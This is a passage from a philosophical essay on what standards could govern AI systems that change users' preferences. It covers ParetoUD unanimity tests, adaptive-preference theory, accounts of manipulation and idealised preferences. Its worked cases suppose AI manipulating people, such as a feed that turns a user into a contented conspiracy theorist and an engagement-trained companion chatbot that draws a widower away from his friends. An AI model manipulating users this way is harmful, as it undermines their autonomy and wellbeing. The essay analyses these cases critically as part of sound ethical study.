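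A government programme like the one in Andhra Pradesh is at least answerable to voters, and the villagers could argue with the people who ran it. A defender of the baseline can therefore welcome the programme and still forbid a company's assistant from doing the same on its own initiative. Parents, teachers, campaigners and governments, who can oppose one another, would still be the ones to change minds.

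But this defence of the baseline gives designers a reason to make an AI leave preferences as they would have been, as the constrained objective does, and no reason to judge everything the AI does by those preferences, as the natural-shifts objective does. Under the natural-shifts objective, the assistant made Derek a miserable poet, and its makers would be responsible for his misery.

The fear of concentrated power also isn't exactly a fear of moving people from their baselines. The philosopher Joan McGregor criticises baseline accounts of coercion for ignoring differences in bargaining power, and one could make a similar complaint here. A search engine that moves every voter slightly from their baseline could decide an election, while a tutor who moves one child far from hers threatens nobody's liberty. Someone who fears the search engine more should care about how many people it reaches,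 whether it pushes them all the same way, and how easily they can leave. A measure of how far one person has moved includes none of these factors.

Both supports are contested moral claims. A utilitarian, who judges conduct by its results, would say that if one sentence from the assistant could have prevented illness in the village, keeping quiet was as bad as causing the same amount of illness. The philosopher James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who plans to do the same, but finds the boy already drowning in the bath and watches. Rachels thought the second man behaved no better. A critic could reply that the difference between killing and letting die matters in other cases, but is hard to see in this one because both men are so wicked. Better data about people's preferences wouldn't settle this disagreement.

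Even people who accept the distinction think some roles carry a duty to act. A lifeguard can't excuse himself by saying he merely allowed a swimmer to drown. Alice asked her assistant to help her eat better, so it isn't a mere bystander when she orders a burger. Designers therefore have to decide what responsibilities an AI has taken on before they can say what it merely allows.

Still, people with very different moral views could accept the limit for different reasons. A liberal might want people to run their own lives, and a religious conservative might not want a distant company to weaken her children's faith. A utilitarian might expect designers who trusted their own judgement to make mistakes on an enormous scale. Even someone who agrees with Nussbaum could accept it. Nussbaum's chapter is about the principles governments should adopt, and someone who agrees with those principles could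 want governments to act on them without wanting a software company to do so.

They might disagree about a harder case. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought of the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot, and didn't yet see it as a violation of her rights. If she had mentioned her bruises to an assistant, it could have changed how she saw her marriage by telling her that she had rights. The liberal and the utilitarian would probably want it to tell her, but a conservative who believed that wives should stay with their husbands might want it to keep quiet.

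## Requiring every version of the person to agree

People who disagree about whose preferences should guide an AI might still accept an action that every version of the user would welcome. A rule built on this idea wouldn't have to choose between natural Bob and influenced Bob, which makes it the most promising way to avoid taking sides. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

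EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ(π) is the policy's expected total reward when the reward function of preference state θ scores every step. A preference state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring.

Inaction always passes this condition because it ties with itself, so the condition alone would let an AI do nothing even when every self wanted it to do more. ParetoUD therefore adds an efficiency condition, which forbids the AI from choosing a passing policy if another passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Unlike the constrained objective, ParetoUD allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues wanted this because some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, may be valuable mainly for how they change people.

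The rule's main merit is that it never compares how strongly two selves feel. It compares each self's scores for a policy only with that self's scores for inaction. If influenced Bob multiplied all his scores by ten, the same policies would pass. The bidding contest between the two Bobs would also end, because neither could override the other's objection with higher scores.

### A third option for Bob

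If the AI shows Bob conspiracy content at k of H steps and does nothing at the others, natural Bob's total is 10H − 110k. Doing nothing at every step gives him 10H, so even one exposure fails the test, regardless of how much the influenced Bob would enjoy it.

Suppose the AI can also show a documentary about how conspiracy theories spread. Natural Bob finds it mildly interesting. Influenced Bob dislikes it, but less than he dislikes getting nothing. The table also includes a third version of Bob, weary Bob, who is tired of the subject.

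| Score per step | AI does nothing | Conspiracy content | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 | 12 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 | −90 |
| Weary Bob | 10 | −100 | 5 |

If only natural and influenced Bob are reachable, the documentary passes, because both prefer it to inaction. The efficiency condition then rules inaction out. But if the AI could also turn Bob into weary Bob, weary Bob's mild objection would leave inaction as the only policy that passes. The rule ignores the strength of preferences, so this would be true even if influenced Bob rated the documentary at a million.

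The test also applies to totals, so it can, oddly, approve a plan that includes conspiracy content. Suppose weary Bob is unreachable and the AI runs for 56 steps, showing 55 documentaries and one piece of conspiracy content. Natural Bob's total would be 55 × 12 − 100 = 560, the same as under inaction, and influenced Bob's would be −4,850 instead of −5,600, so the plan passes. It is also efficient, because any change that helped natural Bob would leave influenced Bob worse off.

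Carroll and colleagues say that the condition guarantees no harm to any self. Natural Bob might object that 55 documentaries don't justify showing him something he never wants to see. A designer could instead require agreement at every step, but that would forbid anything unpleasant at first but worthwhile later, such as a language course that every self is glad of overall.

Sometimes several policies pass and the selves disagree about which is best. In an example from the paper's appendix, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI can talk Taylor into either. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst. Both careers pass, and ParetoUD picks between them arbitrarily. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a better method might share the gains fairly among the selves, but the designer would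 then probably have to compare the sizes of those gains. A self could also benefit from lying again. If the cook falsely claimed to prefer being stuck to teaching, only cooking would pass.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Similar tests already existed for governments. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew takes this to mean that, after the nudge, the person would be glad of it if they had plenty of time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought.

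Even this requires a view about what is irrational. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise their contribution to £200. They would rather have the money now because they care little about their distant future. Whether they would welcome the nudge in ideal conditions depends on whether caring so little about the future is a mistake to correct, and theorists of rationality disagree about that.

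Sunstein later examined the test with the philosopher L. A. Paul in *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025). They explain that the test is appealing because it can be seen as respecting people's own judgements and promoting their welfare, since people may be uniquely placed to know whether a choice made them better off. But they argue that it gives no single answer for experiences that transform a person's life, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

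Pettigrew also credits them with a more damaging objection, that the nudge may have produced the approval. Influenced Bob is glad he was converted because the conversion made him glad. Pettigrew adds that even a long campaign of subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could pass the test if the victim came to value the result enough.

One possible fix is to require the person's agreement both before and after their preferences change, which is close to what ParetoUD does. This would protect a contentedly childless person whom a government wants to steer into adopting a child. But Pettigrew thinks this test fails too, and compares two people to explain why.

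| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so the repaired test permits the nudge. Yet this person would have valued a child-free life at 120, with slight regret, but values their actual life at 12. Pettigrew thinks they would have been better off without the child.

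ParetoUD makes the same kind of mistake with Charlie and his water target. It recommends frightening him into aiming for three units, because no version of him objects. Before the AI intervenes, Charlie drinks one unit and scores his situation at −1. Afterwards he drinks two and scores it at −5. Each self agrees that the policy is better than inaction, but Charlie ends up more dissatisfied than he was at the start.

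Pettigrew's solution still requires agreement before and after, but each time it uses a weighted average of the values held by the person's different selves. Suppose that before adopting, the person gives their present self three times the weight of their future self. Parenthood is then worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 to the unhappy parent, which is less than 120, so the test forbids the nudge. For the happy parent it is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so the test permits it.

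The weighted test therefore reverses both of unanimity's results. It permits a government to push someone into a life they currently don't want, and before the adoption any weight above 1/30 on the future parent would be enough. Pettigrew limits this by requiring the weights to be the person's own, so a government would have to know them or have strong evidence of how the person would set them. But his test registers the unhappy parent's loss only by comparing how one self feels about life with how another does, and unanimity was attractive because it made no such comparison.

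### Improvements that never run in a circle

Unanimity can't rank two ways of life if each version of the person prefers the one it is used to. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2013) tries to rank them by whether a person could move from one to the other in small steps, each welcome at the time. If the person could not return in the same way, the second way of life might count as better, even though their preferences changed as they moved.

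His theory relies on what he calls adaptive preferences. He doesn't mean Elster's sour grapes, but a general tendency to grow attached to what one has. Let ρ(x) stand for the preferences a person settles into after consuming a bundle of goods x for long enough. Preferences are adaptive if the following holds for any two bundles:

if y is better than x under ρ(x), then y is better than x under ρ(y)

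The same must hold with "at least as good as" in place of "better than". For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after getting used to it.

An improvement sequence is a series of bundles in which the person prefers each bundle to the one before, judging by the preferences the earlier bundle produced. Von Weizsäcker proves that if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions, no such sequence returns to its starting point.

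He also gives a short proof for a special case, in which a utility function U measures satisfaction and people get the most out of any bundle once they are used to it:

U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ …

Each "<" holds because the new bundle is an improvement, and each "≤" because the person then gets used to it. Satisfaction rises with every move, so the person can't arrive back at x₀. This version compares satisfaction under different preferences. The general proof uses only rankings, and it needs more assumptions:

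- Only the person's own past consumption changes their preferences.
- Preferences are continuous, so a small enough change in the bundles or the preferences never reverses a strict preference.
- More is better. Whatever the person's preferences, they prefer a bundle that has more of every good the other bundle contains.
- With two goods, take any bundle and draw the curves joining it to all the bundles that the person likes equally well, under two different sets of preferences. The curves must either coincide or meet only at that bundle.
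- With more than two goods, the condition on curves must hold in every two-dimensional slice of the space of bundles. In addition, if a person can improve from x to z by way of y, they must also be able to do it by way of some mixture of x and z.

Adaptive preferences alone aren't enough, as von Weizsäcker shows with three bundles. Someone used to A ranks them B, A, C from best to worst. Someone used to B ranks them C, B, A, and someone used to C ranks them A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive, yet the person would move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A.

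He also proves a converse. Suppose preferences are continuous, more is better, and no improvement sequence leads back to its starting point. Suppose too that a person with a fixed budget ends up buying the same bundle whatever preferences they started with. Then their preferences are adaptive, and there is a fixed scale V that ranks y above x exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. Welfare could then be compared even when preferences change.

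The mathematics shows which bundles a person can reach by successive improvements. To treat these improvements as real gains, von Weizsäcker adds the axiom that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even knowing that their wants will change, provided they expect never to end up back at the start. He acknowledges that this is the only point where he makes an evaluative comparison between different preferences.

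As evidence that the conditions hold, von Weizsäcker cites research on consumer demand in which buying more of something in the past goes with wanting more of it now. Habits of this kind are common, but Derek's preferences don't follow this pattern. He wants to be a poet until he is one, and then wants to stop, so his improvements lead back to where he started. The same is true of Bykvist's person, who wants to be married only while single.

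Bob's preferences are adaptive, because each version of Bob prefers what he is used to, but they violate the condition that more is better. Natural Bob wants less conspiracy content and influenced Bob wants more, so it cannot count as a good under both sets of preferences. Where he ends up may also depend on where he starts. The theory also does not yet cover flattery and persuasion, although an AI could use both to change what someone wants.

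Even when all the conditions hold, a critic could reject the axiom. Suppose an app shifts a woman's evenings from novels to video games, one minute at a time. She always welcomes more of either, and each day she slightly prefers the new mixture. By von Weizsäcker's standard she ends up better off, even though she would have hated the final mixture when she first installed the app. If every version of her had to agree, her earlier self's objection would be enough to prevent the change from counting as an improvement.

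### Who has a veto

ParetoUD doesn't choose between selves, but its designers still have to decide which selves to count. Carroll and colleagues' definition includes every self the AI could bring about, even through actions it never takes. Weary Bob can therefore block the documentary even if watching it would never make Bob weary. A more persuasive AI could turn Bob into more kinds of person, each with a veto, so it might be forbidden to show a documentary that a less persuasive AI would be allowed to show.

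One could instead count only the selves who would exist under the proposed policy or under inaction. Merely possible people such as weary Bob would then lose their veto. But suppose an assistant recommends a faulty car seat to a mother and never mentions the fault, which she would not discover by herself. A well-informed version of her would object, but that version would exist only if the assistant disclosed the fault, so her objection would not count. Giving possible selves a veto would protect the mother, but it would also give one to weary Bob.

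Designers could also include selves nobody can become, such as a perfectly informed Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that each addition makes the test harder to pass but the efficiency condition easier to meet, because any alternative policy must satisfy one more self. Designers might also want to exclude some selves. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a past or future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. A designer who excluded influenced Bob on those grounds would be making a substantive judgement about his beliefs.

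The rule also leaves the problem of defining inaction unsolved. Suppose "nothing" means a blank page, and natural Bob finds a blank page so irritating that he scores it at −150. Conspiracy content would then pass, since both Bobs would prefer it to the blank page.

Finally, the rule defaults to inaction whenever the selves disagree about whether a policy is at least as good. A policy passes if every self rates it equal to inaction, but fails if some selves love it and others rate it below inaction. Influenced Bob would much rather have constant conspiracy content than inaction, yet his objection to inaction has no effect. The opposite rule would make constant conspiracy content the default and permit inaction only if every self rated it at least as high. Influenced Bob could then veto inaction, and natural Bob's objection to the content would have no effect. The rule needs some default, but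 the selves' scores don't determine which one. Choosing inaction fits the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but a utilitarian would want a different argument for that choice.

### When only inaction passes

The examples give some support to Kanwal and Tran's charge that the rule makes alignment trivial, since ParetoUD recommends inaction in four out of five. Carroll and colleagues accept that conservatism is the rule's main weakness, but add that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its designers might reflect on whether to build it.

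That is a good answer for a feed that can show only conspiracy content or a blank page. It is less convincing for Diana's trainer or the assistant that reminds a man to do his knee exercises, since Diana and the man both object beforehand. A therapy chatbot might fail for the same reason if a depressed patient wanted to be left alone. An assistant that talked to someone for years might also fail, because it could perhaps turn them into a person who resented almost anything. If nearly every ambitious system fails the requirement, designers can learn little from a failure about whether their own system is bad.

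Von Weizsäcker would also see a drawback in waiting for agreement. He praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have voted against, and who change people's preferences until they see the products as improvements. He thinks majority voting leads to stagnation because people cling to what they have, and requiring unanimity would be even stricter. But a company that turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist could describe itself as that kind of entrepreneur.

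A company could use the rule only to decide what its AI may do without asking, and require the user's consent for everything else. Diana could then have her nudges if she had asked for them in advance. The designers would have to decide that her request should count for more than the objections she makes from the couch, which is a procedural choice about how an AI may change people.

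## Standards for acceptable preference change

A rule about how an AI may change people could let designers avoid judging what kind of people they become. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests such a rule for moral preferences: an AI should follow "legitimate" changes and might ignore others. Designers could give someone's later answers more weight if they are better considered, or use training methods that tolerate noise if the answers merely fluctuate.

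To tell these apart, designers need a standard for judging how preferences change. Four invented cases show how the main candidates differ:

- A history teacher talks a student out of becoming an accountant. Her arguments are good, but her jokes and her obvious love of the subject do much of the work.
- A therapist treats a patient who avoids people because he wrongly believes they dislike him. After six months of exercises, he enjoys company.
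- A cult recruiter befriends a lonely woman and takes her on retreats with little sleep and no phones. A year later the group is her whole life, and she says she has never been happier.
- A companion chatbot remembers everything a widower tells it and always seems pleased to hear from him. It never pretends to be human. Its makers trained it to keep people talking, and he comes to prefer it to his friends.

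Many people would accept the first two changes, object to the third and disagree about the fourth. A purely procedural standard would have to explain these reactions without judging the merits of history, company, the cult's teachings or affection for machines.

### Being able to stop

Nora Ammann proposes that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate value changes and preventing legitimate ones, as *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* outlines. She borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures behind a government's power. She provisionally judges a change by how far people determine it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

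In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs on her. Finley picks up the taste from videos that a recommender shows him. Ammann approves of Daniel's change and objects to Elsa's. She considers Finley's case mixed because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz and the company's commercial interests shaped the feed.

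The therapist's patient does well on this test because he asked for the change and can end the sessions. The student also does well, provided he can still go back to accountancy. The recruit chose her first retreat freely, but the retreats then weakened her ability to step back. The widower can delete his app in seconds, so his change looks better than the recruit's.

However, the recruit may also be free to leave, in that nobody physically stops her. She stays because she no longer wants to go, which is also true of the widower and of a happily married woman. We have to distinguish attachments that impair people's judgement from attachments that express it before we can say that the recruit has lost the ability to leave, while the wife simply loves her husband. Exhaustion and confiscated phones are good evidence of impairment, but the chatbot uses neither.

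The test would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow respected each person's control over the change. Ammann accepts this drawback. Anyone who would still press the button thinks that some results matter more than how people arrive at them.

### Standing by a desire after learning its history

The philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, asks whether people would disown a desire if they knew how they acquired it. His example is a revolutionary who has forgotten that kidnappers once tortured her. If she is devoted to the cause only because of the torture, and would reject the cause if she learned this, her devotion is not autonomous.

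An earlier version of the theory, as Mele quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), set three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Their lack of resistance did not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Their reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

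A patient who resisted his therapist's exercises for months would fail the first condition, even if he was delighted with the outcome. The later version handles his case better because it depends on how he feels about the result in light of its history. As Christman explains, someone can think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave her.

The test for the widower is how he would feel if he learned that engineers had rewarded the chatbot for holding his attention. He might feel used and want to be rid of his affection, or he might not mind, the way people don't mind learning that a barista's friendliness is company policy. Two users with identical histories could therefore get different verdicts, so this standard depends more on the person's own reaction than Ammann's does.

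The recruit would probably stand by her devotion, but her approval may be a product of the retreats, just as the influenced Bob's approval was a product of his conversion. Asking her to reflect on that approval would raise the same doubt about the new reflection. Christman ends this regress by excluding reflection under distorting conditions, such as drugs, torture, intimidation and an education that severely limits people's chances to raise questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that these requirements are stringent and that victims of oppression may not meet them. The recruit may not meet them either.

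The list of distortions contains a judgement about education. A convent school and a debating club both influence which questions children think are worth asking, but the convent's influence is more likely to count as a distortion under the list. Parents who want their children to inherit a faith might say that a habit of doubting everything distorts judgement more than a convent education does.

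Some theorists go further and deny that people who submit to another's authority are autonomous, however freely they chose to submit. This would settle the recruit's case, but it would also mean that nuns and soldiers are not autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) warns that such a theory reserves autonomy for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable.

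Other critics think Christman's test is too lenient. Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012) argues that it excludes only deep alienation, so a widower who was merely uneasy about his chatbot would pass. A review of Christman's later book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people who have never examined their lives could count as autonomous because of what they would conclude if they did. Other people could then work out that conclusion on their behalf. An AI that used the standard would be working out conclusions that it was also influencing.

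### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Designers could instead look for something wrong in how the influencer acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The groups contain competing versions, and the choice of version changes which influences count as manipulation.

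| Manipulation as | Teacher | Therapist | Recruiter | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Partly, if the patient doesn't follow the technique | Yes, while he hides his aim | Yes, if the widower doesn't know why it is so warm |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery, by the influencer's own standards | No | No | Not if he believes what he teaches | Unclear whose standards apply |
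| Trickery, by objective standards | Only if history doesn't deserve the enthusiasm | No, since the patient's fears were false | Only if the teachings or the feelings he arouses are faulty | Only if affection for a program is misplaced |
| Pressure short of coercion | Slight, if the student fears disappointing her | Slight, if the patient wants to please her | Yes, if leaving means losing every friend | Yes, if it sounds hurt when he logs off |

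Taken literally, "bypassing reason" describes subliminal messages and hypnosis as films portray them, but none of the four cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence is more useful, but it misses nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. Defining it as any non-rational influence includes those, but it also includes the teacher's jokes and dressing up for a job interview. One could reply that emotions can be part of good reasoning. We would then have to say which emotional appeals are acceptable, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

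On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to give people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, or to fix their attention on what matters less. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. One difficulty is deciding whose standards determine what is faulty. If the standards are the influencer's own, a sincere recruiter tricks nobody. If they are objective, we can't judge the recruiter until we know whether his teachings are true, or the chatbot until we know whether a program is a fitting object of affection.

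The philosopher Michael Klenk describes manipulators as negligent because they disregard whether their method shows people any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. This description fits a chatbot whose makers kept whatever held people's attention, but not a teacher who cared whether her student could see the point of history. However, it relies on a view of what counts as a reason. The widower's loneliness gives him a reason to enjoy the chatbot, while his friends' need for him gives him a reason to use it less.

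Identifying pressure depends less on such views, because we can describe what would happen to someone who refused without judging the teachings. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. However, a therapist who will continue only if the patient does his exercises also attaches a consequence to refusing, and many people would call that condition reasonable. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

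Robert Noggle has tried to unite two forms of manipulation, trickery and pressure, by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He sees it as a matter of degree that depends on a cluster of features, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities and hiding what one is doing. In his view it isn't typically bad, because people often use mild forms of it to put one another at ease.

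Even clear manipulation can be defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical examples of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers, and a man who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Detecting manipulation perfectly would therefore not be enough to determine how an AI should behave.

### Constraints with adjustable limits

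Kanwal and Tran turn related ideas into constraints on an AI that is trying to improve someone's well-being. Besides the cap on influence, they propose four:

| Constraint | Requirement | What designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ · D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh | The layers of preference, a measure of conflict between them, the discount γ and the limit |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(ξ; θ_H) < ε_refl | The date of the final judgement, a measure of dissatisfaction and the limit |
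| Epistemic integrity | E[error in b at t + 1] ≤ error in b at t, for every belief b that influences preferences | The relevant beliefs and the standard of evidence |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it favours keeping their options open | A measure of options and a way to trade them against other benefits |

D_coh measures how much the layers of a person's preferences, from momentary urges to lasting values, conflict over which action to take in situation s_t. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, ξ, when they look back on it with their final preferences, θ_H.

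The coherence constraint can favour the cult recruiter over the teacher. Suppose the student is torn between history and his family's plans for him for ten months, with a conflict score of 0.3 a month. The recruit has a score of 0.8 a month for two months, then becomes wholly devoted and has no further conflict. Without discounting, his total is 3.0 and hers is 1.6, so a limit of 2 on total conflict would forbid the teacher's influence and allow the recruiter's. A designer could choose another limit or measure, but would need a view about how much inner conflict is healthy.

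Whether the recruit endorses the change in her preferences depends on when she is asked. After one year she approves of everything that has happened to her, but ten years later, having left the group, she may be appalled. The date is a modelling choice, and Kanwal and Tran say that such choices "encode substantive normative commitments".

Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, though there is some evidence that correcting these can change people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran found that students' educational preferences changed when they learned that their folk theories were wrong. The recruiter breaks the rule if he convinces the woman that the world will end in March, but not if he convinces her that obedience is the highest virtue. The chatbot doesn't break it either if it wins the widower's affection without misleading him. The rule can also be too strict because it applies to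 every relevant belief at every step. A teacher might break it by starting with a simplified story that she corrects a week later.

Researchers often measure empowerment by how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Four buttons that reliably produce four different results can score 2 bits of information, while four that produce the same result score 0. The score is the same whether the results are four careers or four flavours of ice cream, so someone has to decide which options matter. Kanwal and Tran add that an AI should preserve people's capacity to change their beliefs and preferences. Otherwise, a widower might keep all his friends' phone numbers but gradually lose any wish to call them.

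As with the cap on influence, Kanwal and Tran regard the open parameters as partly normative choices, and they call their constraints "not uniquely correct". Designers could ask users to set the limits, but an AI can also change people's preferences about how they change, which would start another regress. The goal requires a further judgement, because Kanwal and Tran define the well-being that the AI tries to improve as including "objective dimensions of human flourishing", and somebody has to decide what those are.

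### What people would want under better conditions

A preference that was formed badly isn't always worth discarding, and often nobody can find out how it was formed. Designers could instead use idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want under specified better conditions. The simplest condition is knowing the facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there.

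Roderick Firth set out a more demanding version in 1952. On his theory, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to an EPFL summary, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Limiting the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts keeps the definition from being circular. Richard Brandt used a similar observer in 1959, mainly as a standard for checking moral judgements.

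It is hard to say how this observer would react to the widower and his chatbot. A dispassionate observer might not understand what loneliness is like, and one who felt lonely might be too easily impressed by the chatbot. Critics also doubt that anyone can imagine how a being who knows everything would react.

Yudkowsky applies idealisation to humanity as a whole. His proposed AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed strongly enough. According to *What I Think, If Not Why*, the aim is to keep the designers from imposing their own values on the AI.

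Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how the procedure would discard some desires. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky extrapolates from that hope and excludes the murder from the result.

The proposal includes safeguards for cases where extrapolation is unreliable. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the possible results diverged too widely, an early version of the AI would ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down instead of guessing. He also thinks that someone helping a friend should not normally go beyond what the friend would readily accept after an explanation.

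### Choosing an idealisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that idealised preferences cannot have the authority that some of their defenders want. If a robot had the goal of making paperclips written into it, we could give it more information and check that the goal stayed the same. But people's values are a tangle of feelings, habits and principles, which idealisation has to turn into a consistent set. If a person's true values are defined as the result of this process, we can't check whether the process has preserved them.

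Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Before reading it she might call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. Whoever designs an idealisation of her has to decide whether her ideal self reads the book, and knowing exactly what it would do to her doesn't settle that.

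The order of experiences may matter too. If the recruit heard the cult's sermons before reading the memoirs of former members, they might want a different life than if they had read the memoirs first, even though they would have the same information either way.

One of the three ways Carlsmith considers for choosing a procedure is to look for one that is best regardless of what the person thinks. Full information is the strongest candidate, but it leaves open how to weigh conflicting values and why someone should decide calmly instead of passionately. A person with full information might also be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who would rather create vast patterns of light than a world of happy puppies and can't explain why to the present Carlsmith.

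The designer could instead use the procedure that the person favours. But people may be undecided about procedures, and under this approach they can't be mistaken about the one they choose. The approach also gives some desires priority over others without explaining why. For example, Fred hates Steve and hopes to outgrow his hatred, and both are facts about what Fred wants. Giving priority to the hope seems right to most of us, but partly because we think murder is wrong.

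The last possibility is to use the procedure that the person would favour after idealisation, but this is circular because idealising the person already requires a procedure. Successful brainwashing could also win the person's approval at the end, so that approval isn't enough to justify a procedure.

Defenders can reply that these differences may not matter much in practice. Perhaps almost every reasonable procedure would lead the recruit to keep her savings rather than give them to a man who predicts the end of the world. Carlsmith grants that even partial agreement could be useful. For example, hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats, even if they disagreed about much else.

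Nobody has run these procedures, so it is unknown whether agreement extends much further. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) relied on the idea that fully rational people would come to want the same things. But in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects the earlier book's answer to whether reason can criticise what people want for its own sake, and looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

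Agreement between procedures for idealising people depends on which procedures we include. If a cult's retreats counted, the results would diverge. Leaving them out seems reasonable, but the designer has to do so before measuring agreement. Even among respectable procedures, agreement may support prohibitions better than advice. Most informed versions of a cult recruit might refuse to hand over their savings, while informed versions of a student could be content as historians or accountants.

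Carlsmith suggests treating ideal selves as advisers and leaving people to decide which of them to trust. An assistant that acted on the wishes of someone's ideal self, against what that person now wants, would make that decision for them.

### Which standards assume least

A standard can ignore the content of a preference and still depend on a contested value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) openly uses such a standard. Its criteria are whether people have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their ends, and have a say in governing the systems that shape their choices. The paper treats agency as "both constitutive and procedural", so it counts being in charge of one's life as part of what makes that life good. A woman who has vowed lifelong obedience to a religious order might disagree, and an AI that kept her options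 open would be working against her ideal.

The standards with the fewest assumptions depend on whether the AI lied about something people can check, hid its purpose or made it hard to leave. People with very different religions and politics can often agree on whether it did these things, and few of them approve of using fraud to win converts. These standards still require some judgement about which facts an AI must disclose and which obstacles to leaving are unfair, but not a full account of a good life.

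Carlsmith discusses another test that seems neutral, which is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If the recruiter's retreats could have convinced the woman of any doctrine, that counts against them. But a child who grows up in one town and loves it would probably have loved another town just as much. So we need a further reason to condemn the retreats but accept the child's upbringing.

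Christman's test requires more assumptions than a ban on lying because it needs a list of distortions, but it leaves much of the verdict to the person whose preferences changed. Standards based on objective trickery, limits on inner conflict or ideal observers leave less to that person, because the designer decides which emotions are fitting, how much conflict is healthy or which traits are ideal.

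Designers who used only the least demanding standards could stop a recruiter who hid his aims, and they would not object to the teacher or the therapist. They would also have to accept the chatbot if its makers told the widower how they had trained it and it let him leave without pleading with him to stay. Anyone who still objected to the chatbot would have to explain what is wrong with preferring a program to one's friends.

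## Whether the difficulty is technical or ethical

People may disagree about the widower and his chatbot only because they know too little about him. Perhaps he once told his daughter that he would rather talk to a machine than be a burden, or perhaps he is ashamed of how much he uses it. An engineer could reasonably hope that enough facts like these would end the disagreement. Others think some disagreement would remain no matter how much people knew about him, because it is about ethics or about who should decide.

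### The case for richer models

On the technical view, the difficulty is that current models of people record what someone wants at each moment but leave out what she thinks of being influenced, which may change far less than her other preferences. Diana's wish for a nudge varies with her energy, but she may believe, tired or not, that a trainer she has hired is entitled to push her. Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy theories, yet both might resent a feed that chose its material to keep them watching. A system that asked them about influence often enough, and observed how they reacted when they found out what had influenced them, might learn a rule that every version of them accepts.

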